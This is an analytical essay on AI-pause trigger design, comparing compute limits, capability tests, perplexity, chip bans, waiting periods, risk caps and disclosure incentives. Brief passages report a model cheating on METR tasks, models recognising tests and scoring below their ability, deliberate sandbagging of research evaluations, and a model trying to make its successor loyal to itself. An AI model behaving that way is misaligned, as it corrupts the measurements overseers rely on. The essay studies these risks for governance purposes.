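A regulator can apply a compute trigger using only arithmetic. At the training speed assumed earlier, 40,000 H100 chips perform about 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the regulator has set the line at 10²⁶ and knows Alder's plan, it can refuse the plan before training starts, so the dangerous model is never built.

With a capability trigger, Alder has to build the model to find out whether it sets off the trigger. By the time a test shows that the model can break into a well-defended network, Alder's staff may be using it and a thief could copy it. Alder can test the copies it saves during training, which gives some warning, but a new ability may appear between tests.

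Compute is also easier than capability for outsiders to check, though not from a distance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training its own successor looks, from outside, exactly like one answering questions about recipes. It compares the problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from far away. Inspectors verifying a compute limit therefore have to go inside, where they can compare Alder's account with its cloud supplier's records or the number of chips in the building. To verify a capability, they need the model itself, good software to run it and enough time to learn what it can do.

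The drawback of a compute trigger is that compute measures risk only indirectly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level, and compute is only a rough indicator of that level. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls it an imperfect proxy for risk, because some models trained with a lot of compute are fairly harmless and some trained with little could be dangerous.

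Even with a compute trigger, people can dispute which operations count. Suppose Alder spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and 4 × 10²⁵ on later training that teaches the model to reason. It is over a 10²⁶ threshold if the rule counts both stages and under it if the rule counts only pretraining. If Alder trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the rule also has to specify whether the large model's compute counts. But lawmakers can settle these questions before any run starts, as California did by including later fine-tuning.

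### How a fixed compute line loses its meaning

A harder problem is that the compute needed to train a given model falls steadily. Suppose a model takes 9 × 10²⁶ operations today, nine times the 10²⁶ limit. If compute needs fall threefold a year, the same model takes 3 × 10²⁶ after one year and 10²⁶ after two. Alder can then build it without setting off the trigger, though it is no less dangerous.

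Threefold a year is close to the halving every eight months that Carlsmith assumed. Epoch AI's central estimate is about sixfold. The table also includes a tenfold rate to show the effect of even faster progress.

| Yearly fall in compute needs | Compute for the same model after two years | When it fits within 10²⁶ | What a 10²⁶ run in two years would take today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 10²⁶ | Two years | 9 × 10²⁶ |
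| Sixfold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | About 15 months | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Tenfold | 9 × 10²⁴ | Just under a year | 10²⁸ |

At the tenfold rate, the model would even fit under the European Union's line of 10²⁵ after two years.

A regulator could lower the threshold each year as the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, and LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends that any threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. But nobody knows the right rate, partly because developers rarely publish their training compute, and errors compound. If the regulator lowers the threshold threefold a year while the compute needed falls sixfold, the threshold is four times too high after two years. If those rates are reversed, it is four times too low and stops models it was never meant to stop.

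Lowering the compute threshold would also soon extend the rule from a few very large companies to many smaller developers, since Kumar and Manning found far more models above 10²⁵ operations than above 10²⁶. Inspectors would have to look for smaller sites too.

In 2024, before AI began to contribute much to AI research, *Training Compute Thresholds* suggested that the link between compute and risk might weaken gradually rather than abruptly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026 that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If he is right, a compute trigger could go out of date faster than a legislature could amend it.

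A compute threshold may itself speed up efficiency gains, because a developer barred from using more compute has a strong reason to put its best researchers on using compute better. Their methods then spread to other companies, including any that never joined the pause. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, believes that efficiency gains already account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

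A model trained with more compute is not always more capable. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. If so, a compute trigger set between the two would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, the stronger model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining alone. OpenAI instead found ways to improve the model with less compute. It was also short of chips, since a run of that size would have taken at least 200,000 of the 500,000 or so it had at the start of the year.

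This was temporary, and Transformer reported that Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to need more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. A regulator can still use compute to identify roughly which companies could be near the frontier, but it is much less reliable for deciding which of two models a few months apart is the dangerous one.

### One model, several scores

Capability evaluations measure what people worry about more directly, but in 2026 two respected testers each gave a single model widely different scores.

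METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower when those runs count as failures than when they count as successes.

Suppose Alder's model had those scores and the trigger were 40 hours, a working week. The lowest count would put the model below the trigger, and the other two would put it above. With a trigger of 100 hours, only the highest count would start a pause. If the rule didn't say how to count cheating, whoever chose the method after seeing the results would be deciding whether to pause. Alder would argue for 11.3 under an own trigger, and Birch would argue for 270 under a shared trigger if it were falling behind.

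It isn't obvious whether a capability test should count cheating as a pass or a failure. A model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the ability to get round a test's rules is close to what a regulator worried about loss of control would want to know about. If cheating counts as failure, it lowers a model's score, so a developer whose model is near the trigger has less reason to train it not to cheat.

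The other case involves no cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments run by the ARC Prize Foundation. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra: 62.7 per cent with its standard harness, the software that surrounds a model during a test, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Only the second score would set off a trigger at 80 per cent. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies, and it probably is for ranking models. The higher score matters more for a pause, because Alder's staff, or a thief, would use the model with the best tools they had.

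A developer could exploit this gap without falsifying anything. It could withhold its best harness, or put off building one, until after the test. The evaluator would honestly report the score for the set-up it tested.

The vaguest triggers don't even produce competing scores. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the company's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, which requires progress between generations of models to run at five times the normal pace for several months. According to the critique, OpenAI never defines a generation's worth of improvement or says how many months it means, and about three years of ordinary progress would have accumulated by the time the threshold was met. The critique also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 documentation that no outside evaluator had examined.

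The critique proposes halting instead when an independent body judges that METR's time horizon has passed two months, or about 340 hours of full-time work. That would be clearer, but it would still need a rule about cheating before anyone could apply it, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored "more than 270" hours on one count and 11.3 hours on another.

A regulator can specify the test, the tools and the scoring method in the rule, and use the highest score that any reasonable set-up gives. This would cause more false alarms, since a model might trigger a pause only by cheating. The details would also need frequent revision. Pachocki notes that the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had largely stopped being informative by GPT-4. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and such a model could score below its real ability even if its developer wanted an accurate result.

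### Amodei's preference for capability thresholds

Amodei knows both kinds of trigger have problems. In September, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), he suggested two ways to pace frontier AI development: limiting the compute that companies use for research on making models more capable, and blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. According to The New Indian Express, he conceded then that limits on inputs may be "gameable".

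By 30 November he preferred capability thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a cap only slows it down. Under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, Alder gains nothing by spending 100 million dollars on safeguards, since Birch can spend nothing and train a model of the same size. Under a capability threshold, Alder can cross once its safeguards are good enough, while Birch has to wait. If Alder gets three months' head start and each month is worth 50 million dollars, it gains 150 million dollars, more than the safeguards cost.

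This argument is strong if the agency can tell whether safeguards work, not just whether they are well documented. Amodei wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, his example is CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, and his essay proposes no values for the thresholds. The agency would therefore have to define both the thresholds and what counts as matching them.

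Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that is hard for companies to game. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its real policy. He also worries that testing and auditing will do little to constrain companies. If he is right, the agency might give Alder its three months' head start merely for writing a better report.

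Amodei's proposals would let government act earlier than a simple test of a finished model would allow. The agency could block a training run inside the company as well as a release. Parekh calls the combination close to a licence to train, because the agency could stop a model it judged too capable for its safeguards even without an imminent risk. Suppose Alder's current model is at the threshold. The agency could refuse the next run, which would remove much of the timing advantage of a compute trigger. But it would have to use tests on the current model to predict what the next one could do, and companies could dispute that prediction in court.

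The choice also has commercial consequences. Parekh points out that a compute cap would directly reduce demand for chips, while capability thresholds would not do so directly. Under a cap, Anthropic might not be able to use all the computing it plans to buy. That doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong, but it is a reason to want to hear it from someone without contracts to buy computing.

### Perplexity

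OpenAI's suggestion falls between a compute trigger and a capability trigger. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) dates Pachocki's post to 22 November, eight days before Altman and Brockman adopted the idea in their essay.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. To get the score, a tester runs the model over text it has never seen and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens, the average is

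$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A lower score means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a sample of the company's own code, which it keeps out of training. The table shows the typical probability for the right token that each score implies, assuming he used natural logarithms.

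| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. One example he gives is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

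Perplexity fixes the worst problem with using compute as a trigger. When researchers find a way to train a better model with the same chips, perplexity falls but the compute figure doesn't change. For this reason, Tenobrus thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone, despite not being sure that it is the right measure for pacing.

Perplexity is still a proxy, and Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses. Developers test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It misses progress after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which makes models much more capable without lowering perplexity. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will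 mean larger gains in intelligence.

OpenAI's own graph illustrates the third weakness. Mowshowitz reads it as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A perplexity trigger would have treated the two models nearly alike. Yet almost everything OpenAI achieved between them, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. A developer at the limit could keep improving its models in the same way.

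The link between score and danger is also visible only in hindsight. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores, and he doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit at 0.70 would therefore mean stopping to look before moving on to scores whose effects are unknown. That is a reasonable use for a proxy, but nobody could claim that 0.71 was safe.

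Companies could also game the number itself:

- Changing how the model divides text into tokens changes the score. Suppose the logarithms for a passage add up to 690 over 1,000 tokens, which gives 0.69 and crosses a 0.70 limit. A model that made equally good predictions but cut the passage into 950 longer tokens would score 0.73 and stay clear. Dividing by the number of characters instead would close this gap.
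- Alder could train on less of whatever the test contains. Pachocki warns that GPT-2 and GPT-3 look worse on code than they were in general, because of what OpenAI had trained them on.
- Alder could give inspectors a slightly spoiled copy. If it blended in enough random guessing to cut every correct probability by 5 per cent, a score of 0.69 would become 0.74. Inspectors would have to confirm that the copy they tested was the one Alder's staff used.

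For now, nobody outside OpenAI can check even the published figures, which come from the company's internal code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch. No other laboratory's scores were available for comparison, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of OpenAI's graph might partly come from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but calls it possible, since the sample of text was small.

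An outside agency could remove some of these objections by choosing secret texts and running the models itself. The test is simple and doesn't depend on a clever harness, so it would leave less to dispute than METR's time horizon. OpenAI hasn't proposed such an agency, and it accepts in its essay that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

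Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability. His agency could use OpenAI's number by setting thresholds partly in perplexity and checking the scores. They disagree mainly over enforcement, because Amodei wants the government to be able to stop a training run and OpenAI gives it no specific role.

### Limiting the chips

Some proposals act further up the supply chain. The "hardwired pause", proposed in 2026, would stop factories from making chips capable of training large models. Verifying it would mean checking what a few chip factories are producing, which is much easier than checking what Alder is doing inside its data centre.

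The difficulty with compute triggers is the AI chips that already exist. If 1 per cent of them, about 200,000 chips, were gathered in one place and each was as fast as an H100, they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about six months.

The existing stock of chips also wouldn't lose its training capacity quickly. If a tenth of the chips failed or were retired each year, 81 per cent would remain after two years. If the compute needed for a given training result had fallen ninefold in that time, the remaining chips could do about seven times as much useful training as the full stock could at the start. Two thirds of the chips would have to drop out every year for wear alone to hold training capacity steady. A ban on production would slow developers that depend on buying more chips, but it wouldn't stop one that already had plenty unless the ban also slowed research into better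 methods.

A ban on making chips therefore needs a second rule for chips already sold. Governments could require owners to register them, license their use for training, or buy them back and destroy them. A 2025 proposal for a "Compute Pause Button" covers use as well as supply, combining limits built into the chips, tracking of where they go and licences for using them. Regulators could apply it to a particular training run. However, chips already in data centres lack hardware designed for such limits, and owners would have physical access to the machines while they looked for a way round the limits.

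A production ban also needs a definition of "capable of training". Nvidia showed with the A800 how quickly a designer can fit a chip to a definition, and chips sold for running finished models could still do some training if a buyer linked enough of them together. The definition would have to cover groups of chips as well as single chips, or else ban many chips that people use for harmless work.

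### Sprinting, hiding and stopping short

Each trigger shifts the temptation somewhere else.

| Trigger | Sprinting | Hiding | Stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Moves into research on efficiency | Harder, because suppliers hold records | Easy and exact |
| Capability tests | Depends on whom the trigger stops | Easier, because few people see the results | Hard to aim for |
| Perplexity | Moves into training after the limit | Harder if inspectors test the real model | Easy, because developers can watch the score |
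| Chip production | Buyers stockpile before the ban | Hard for factories, easier for chips already sold | Designers make chips just outside the definition |

Compute triggers help most against hiding. In the earlier example, if a cloud supplier's records raised the chance of catching Alder from 10 to 60 per cent, the penalty needed to deter it would drop from 3 billion dollars to 500 million. A developer that owns its chips avoids this check unless inspectors can read the machines' logs.

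The same precision makes stopping short easy. Alder can shorten the 90-day run to 85 days and finish with 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations. It knows months ahead that it will stay below the trigger, and it can use those months to improve its methods.

A capability score is harder to aim for than a compute total. Alder can't plan a model to score 79 per cent on a test the model hasn't taken, so it either leaves a wide margin or crosses the trigger by accident. But a company that does cross can hide it through its choice of harness or counting rule, or by saying nothing. A capability trigger therefore leads to less stopping short and more hiding than a compute trigger does. Hiding is worse for the public, because a model that stops short is still what its developer says it is.

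Sprinting depends less on what the trigger measures. A shared capability trigger still makes the leader hurry to reach the threshold, and a compute limit that starts on a set date still gives Alder a reason to begin its largest run the day before. A production ban probably prompts the most obvious rush, as Chinese buyers' orders for Nvidia chips in 2023 suggest, although there is a limit to how fast factories can increase output.

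These differences are a reason to use compute and capability for different purposes. LawAI and *Training Compute Thresholds* both recommend using compute as a filter, so that a large run leads to closer scrutiny. Crossing the compute threshold would then lead to a few million dollars of testing for Alder rather than a 100-day pause, so it would have little reason to stop below the threshold. Whether Alder had to pause would depend on the test results. Alder could still try to mislead the evaluators, but it couldn't avoid them by keeping quiet about the model.

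Because the filter doesn't stop anyone by itself, a regulator can set it low, which also makes it last longer. A filter set at 10²⁵ operations would keep catching models as capable as today's 9 × 10²⁶ model for about four years if the compute needed to train them fell threefold a year, and for about two and a half years if it fell sixfold.

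## Which other rules weaken the incentive to game a trigger?

Even when a compute filter is followed by capability tests, the pause still starts at a threshold, so developers can gain by rushing to it, hiding that they have crossed it or stopping just below it. Five other designs reduce some of those gains, but each gives developers something new to exploit.

### A safety margin measured in time

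Breakout time is how long a rule-breaker would need to get from the permitted level to the dangerous one. A September 2026 proposal would use it to set the line for an AI pause. The regulator would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to turn a permitted model into a dangerous one, and set the line low enough for inspectors to catch the team before it succeeds. The dangers the proposal addresses are AI that improves itself without human help and AI that lets someone carry out a biological attack.

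The trigger has to sit well below the danger point because each model helps to build the next, so progress speeds up. Suppose danger starts at 100 on some scale, and a team needs 12 months to get from 60 to 80 but only six to get from 80 to 100. A trigger at 80 gives inspectors six months to catch a cheat, and a trigger at 60 gives them 18.

A breakout rule also has to count chips, because a team with more chips can train faster. In the earlier example, 300,000 more chips cut the time Alder needed for a run twice the limit from 23 months to less than six. If the rule required a breakout time of at least 12 months, Alder could own only about 190,000 chips. It could still stop just below the limit, but it couldn't use the wait to prepare to exceed it quickly.

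The proposal asks for a breakout time of two to three years, so that the true figure would still be about one year if the estimate were three times too long. It also estimates that AI is only one or two years from full self-improvement at the current pace, so stopping today would not be enough, and it calls for deleting at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Deletion would not remove open-weight models, which anyone can download and which the proposal puts six to eight months behind. A team starting from those would be roughly 18 to 32 months from full self-improvement, so reducing the number of chips would have to provide the rest of the margin.

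The model for this is the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. American officials had estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months, and the negotiators wanted to lengthen that to at least a year. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, far below the 90 per cent or so that a weapon needs, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of it in gas form. For ten years, it also had to limit the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to 5,060. Each limit made the others more useful, since a country with little material and few machines needs a long time to make enough for a bomb, even if it rushes.

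International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, though it slightly exceeded the agreed level of heavy water, a material used in some reactors, twice in 2016. In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored sanctions. About a year later Iran began breaking the limits in stages. It passed the stockpile and enrichment limits in July 2019, reached 20 per cent enrichment in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April. By 2024 the US Secretary of State put its breakout time at one or two weeks. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites.

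The margin gave the world years of warning, as its designers intended. But the warning didn't lead to an agreed response, and by developing new centrifuges after 2019, Iran's engineers gained knowledge that no renewed limit could remove. Because the United States left the deal first, we can't tell from this case whether Iran would have kept to the limits for the full term.

Iran's breakout time was also much easier to calculate. Inspectors could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, and the physics of enrichment is well understood. Nobody knows how much work separates GPT-6 from a model that improves itself, so Alder and the regulator could produce honest estimates that differ by years.

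An adjustable line can also reward leaking or hiding more efficient training methods. Under the proposal, if someone leaks such a method, the regulator would lower the line, perhaps from Model 8 to Model 7, and order the deletion of Model 8. Suppose Alder owns Model 8 and Birch has only reached Model 7. Birch loses nothing when the line drops, so it has a reason to leak the method. Alder has a reason to hide any efficiency gain of its own, because reporting one could mean losing its best model.

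### A wait before a new model helps to build the next

A waiting period restricts what a company does with a trained model, but not the training itself. Anthropic's 14-day rule is one example, and Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

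*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of waiting periods using the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI could improve itself. A 60-day wait delayed simulated superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with every new model. It is still much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei aimed for, because researchers keep working in the meantime with the best model they have already deployed, which is only slightly weaker. These estimates come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so the reason for the small effect is more reliable than the number of days.

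The short wait does make cheating less profitable. If using a new model secretly earns Alder 50 million dollars a month, breaking a 60-day wait earns it about 100 million. With a 30 per cent chance of getting caught, a penalty of about 330 million dollars would deter it, compared with 1 billion if it could hide its use of the model for six months. For a 14-day wait, a penalty of less than 80 million would be enough. Shorter waits are therefore easier to enforce, but they also achieve less.

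According to Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Anthropic's rule covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". A company could also game a rule like this by advancing in small steps. Suppose a model counts as an advance only if it beats the company's previous one by 3 points on an agreed index. Alder could train five models in a row, each 2 points better than the last, and gain 10 points without having to wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the best one that has already completed its wait. The second small step would then be 4 points above that model and would trigger a wait.

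In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested a rule that doesn't need a definition of an advance. Companies could use an AI model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Splitting one big improvement into five small ones would gain Alder nothing, because every model would wait equally long. The public would probably get new models before a company's own researchers could use them, which would leave less progress hidden inside the company. The rule would also slow progress most if AI were improving itself quickly, so people who doubt that this will happen would give up little by accepting the rule.

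But the clock starts when training ends, and that date is hard to determine. Developers keep adjusting a model after its main training run, so Alder could declare a model finished in January and go on improving it until June. One reader raised this problem in the comments on the AI Futures Project's plan, and warned that capabilities would build up for months without real-world feedback on whether the models behaved as intended. Restarting the clock whenever the weights change would deal with the first problem, but it would discourage companies from fixing faults.

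The exemption for safety work is another weak point. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and thinks a regulator would struggle to separate them. It proposes making companies publish the code and results of exempt work, with limited exceptions. Alder could still do capabilities research under the exemption, but it would pay for all the computing and share the findings with Birch. But researchers might avoid using the company's latest methods in safety experiments because publication would reveal them, which would make the experiments less relevant to the newest models.

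Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that any measure on this scale is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and he would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

### Burdens that follow the risk

A rule can also increase obligations as models become more dangerous, instead of imposing them all at a single trigger. The AI Futures Project's plan contains two versions of this.

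The simpler rule controls what companies do with their computing power. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent of it to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable. The government would measure capabilities and adjust the minimums. If it introduced both minimums in full at once, companies would face another cliff, but it could raise them gradually. The plan suggests starting the safety share at about 5 per cent. Each small advance would then bring a small burden, so Alder would have much less reason to stop at any particular point. Gradual burdens don't remove the temptation entirely, since British company owners adjusted their pay even where the tax rate changed gradually.

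The drawback is that Alder now gains by looking weak at every level, not only near one line. It could train a model to do badly on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on such tasks and by having AI systems search the company's records for signs that it had taught the model to fail.

In the more ambitious version, the government limits the risk itself. Outside assessors who have the same access to each company as its employees estimate the chance that its work will cause an irreversible disaster over a coming period. The government takes a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company, and requires the result to stay below a cap. The plan gives the example of keeping existential risk below 1 per cent a month.

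That number comes from the worked example that also supplied the 75 per cent risk in Gan's model. The AI Futures Project supposes that regulation could cut this risk to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, a 40 per cent risk allows each roughly 1 per cent a month.

A monthly limit on risk could permit more total danger the longer companies took, unless the government also capped the total or lowered the monthly figure over time. If the limit were 1 per cent a month for each company, three companies running at that limit would reach a combined risk of 40 per cent after about 17 months and about 60 per cent after 30.

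A risk cap rewards some safety measures that a compute limit can't. If Alder caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, Alder could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing the model. Alder and Birch would also gain from agreeing to use a safer method that needed ten times as much compute. The cap would tighten most in the later stages, when a slowdown is worth more. By contrast, the AI Futures Project finds that a fixed compute share gains most of its extra time early.

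All of this depends on the assessors. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press them for low estimates, and admits that a badly run scheme could crowd out rules that are harder to game. It also notes that a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, and that bias in an assessor's judgement would be hard to prove. A breach of a compute share is easier to prove.

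A field experiment on industrial pollution shows how much it matters who pays the assessor (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI assessor would be harder to check, because the risk of an AI takeover is much harder to remeasure than emissions.

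Auditors' access to AI companies matters too. A reader of the AI Futures Project's plan pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic was voluntary, so a company could narrow it just when an audit threatened to slow its training. Another reader compared this with banking, where the law gives examiners the right to enter.

Complicated rules also take longer to write, and the delay gives companies notice. One reader estimated four to six years from the start of the process to an enforceable rule, while another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. If the first is closer, Alder would have years to race ahead. The AI Futures Project recommends acting in stages, beginning with a temporary halt during which companies must use all their computing power to serve outside customers. It says the government could impose this almost immediately, though companies might still generate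 training data before the halt and use it afterwards.

### Rewards for owning up

Competition authorities face a similar problem with cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices, and many offer leniency to a member that confesses. Under the rules the United States adopted in 1993, the first member to come forward before an investigation begins escapes prosecution if it meets certain conditions. The other firms face fines, and their managers can go to prison. Under those rules, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

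More confessions don't necessarily mean fewer cartels. Nobody can count the cartels that were never formed, so economists must infer deterrence from the ones that authorities find. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller 2009) used 20 years of American cases. Discoveries jumped after the leniency programme changed and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the programme first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Miller estimated that the change raised the rate of detection by 62 per cent and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59 per cent. The second figure depends on the model, since discoveries would also fall if the remaining cartels became better at hiding.

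Europe's first leniency programme, from 1996, looks less impressive. *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (Brenner, 2009) found that it helped investigators get information and finish sooner, but found no clear sign that it made cartels less stable. In a laboratory experiment, *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012), participants formed fewer cartels under leniency, but the surviving cartels were more stable. Paying those who reported a cartel worked better and brought prices down to the competitive level.

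Leniency works on cartels because every member knows that another could confess first. A company that hides a model has no partner who could do this. If Alder hides one, Birch has nothing to confess and probably doesn't know what Alder has built. The people who could expose Alder are its own engineers, its cloud supplier and any embedded evaluators. Paying them for information would probably do more than offering Alder a smaller fine for confessing. If a reward for engineers tripled the chance of catching Alder, the penalty needed to deter it would fall by two thirds.

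The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy is a closer parallel, because it reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if the law protected them from prosecution for what they disclosed. A promise of leniency therefore works best alongside a threat of getting caught.

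A conditional pause adds a difficulty that neither programme has, because the report itself starts the pause. In the earlier example, hiding gave Alder 6 points more than reporting under an own trigger, before any penalty, and a smaller fine would not make up that difference. Under a shared trigger the difference was only 1.5 points, so a modest reward could be enough. A regulator could count the pause from the day of the failed test instead of the day of the report, which would let a prompt reporter restart earlier. If the reward were too generous, Alder might hurry to cross the line first, or Birch might claim to have crossed it when it hadn't.

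### A line that nobody can see

If Alder doesn't know where the trigger is set, it can't stop just below it. It also can't tell which test results to hide, so it would have to conceal all its strongest ones. On this argument, a regulator should keep the trigger secret or vague.

Experiments on climate cooperation suggest the opposite. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg had people in groups of ten decide how much of their money to contribute to a common effort. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone suffered a large loss. Groups that knew the threshold usually contributed enough, even when the size of the loss was uncertain. But when the threshold could lie anywhere within a wide range, cooperation collapsed.

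The reason is that one more contribution reduces the risk of disaster more when the range of possible thresholds is narrow. Suppose each person loses 50 points if the group misses the threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range 100 points wide, contributing one more point cuts the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. That is worth half a point to the contributor, so a selfish player keeps the point. In a range 20 points wide, the same contribution is worth 2.5 points, so the player contributes. *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), a second experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, found such a dividing line between narrow ranges, where groups often avoided disaster, and wide ones, where they almost never did.

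Those thresholds represented natural limits, and crossing them hurt everyone. AI has a similar threshold, the point at which a model becomes uncontrollable, but nobody knows where it is. A public trigger gives rivals a definite number to cooperate around, which is a reason not to hide it.

A secret line drawn by a regulator works differently if only the company that crosses it has to pause. In the earlier example, each extra 1 per cent of compute was worth 2 million dollars to Alder, and a pause cost it 100 million. If the line is equally likely to be anywhere in a band 40 percentage points wide, each further point adds 2.5 million dollars to Alder's expected loss. That is more than the point is worth, so Alder stops at the bottom of the band, usually well below the real line. If the band is 60 points wide, each further point adds only about 1.7 million, and Alder has reason to carry on through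 the whole band. A little uncertainty about the line therefore makes a company more careful, but a lot can lead it to ignore the line.

A secret threshold would be hard to maintain. The first company to trigger the pause would reveal roughly where the threshold was, and officials could tell a favoured company earlier. Courts also expect the law to tell people what it forbids. A secret rule for choosing whom to examine is less objectionable. The US tax authority, for example, keeps secret the formula that scores tax returns for audit. An AI regulator could similarly keep its criteria for closer testing secret while publishing the threshold for a pause.

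### The designs compared

In the table, "evidence" means that researchers or inspectors have observed the effect somewhere, though never in an AI pause. "Reasoning" includes calculations and computer models.

| Design | Sprinting | Hiding | Stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breakout margin** | Weaker if companies must delete models above the line (reasoning) | Stronger for gains in efficiency (reasoning) | Less dangerous, because the margin gives warning (evidence from Iran) |
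| **Waiting period** | Slightly weaker, because a new model speeds up research later (reasoning) | Gains are small if the wait is short (reasoning) | Companies may train many small steps (reasoning) |
| **Rising burdens or a risk cap** | Stronger if the rule takes years to write (reasoning) | Moves into the risk estimates (evidence from Indian factories) | Weaker than at a cliff (reasoning), but still present (evidence from British taxes) |
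| **Rewards for disclosure** | Stronger if the reward is too generous (reasoning) | Weaker (evidence from cartels and polluters) | Little change (reasoning) |
| **Hidden line** | Little change (reasoning) | Harder, because companies don't know what to conceal (reasoning) | Moves further below the line if the band is narrow (reasoning); restraint fails if uncertainty is wide (evidence from experiments) |
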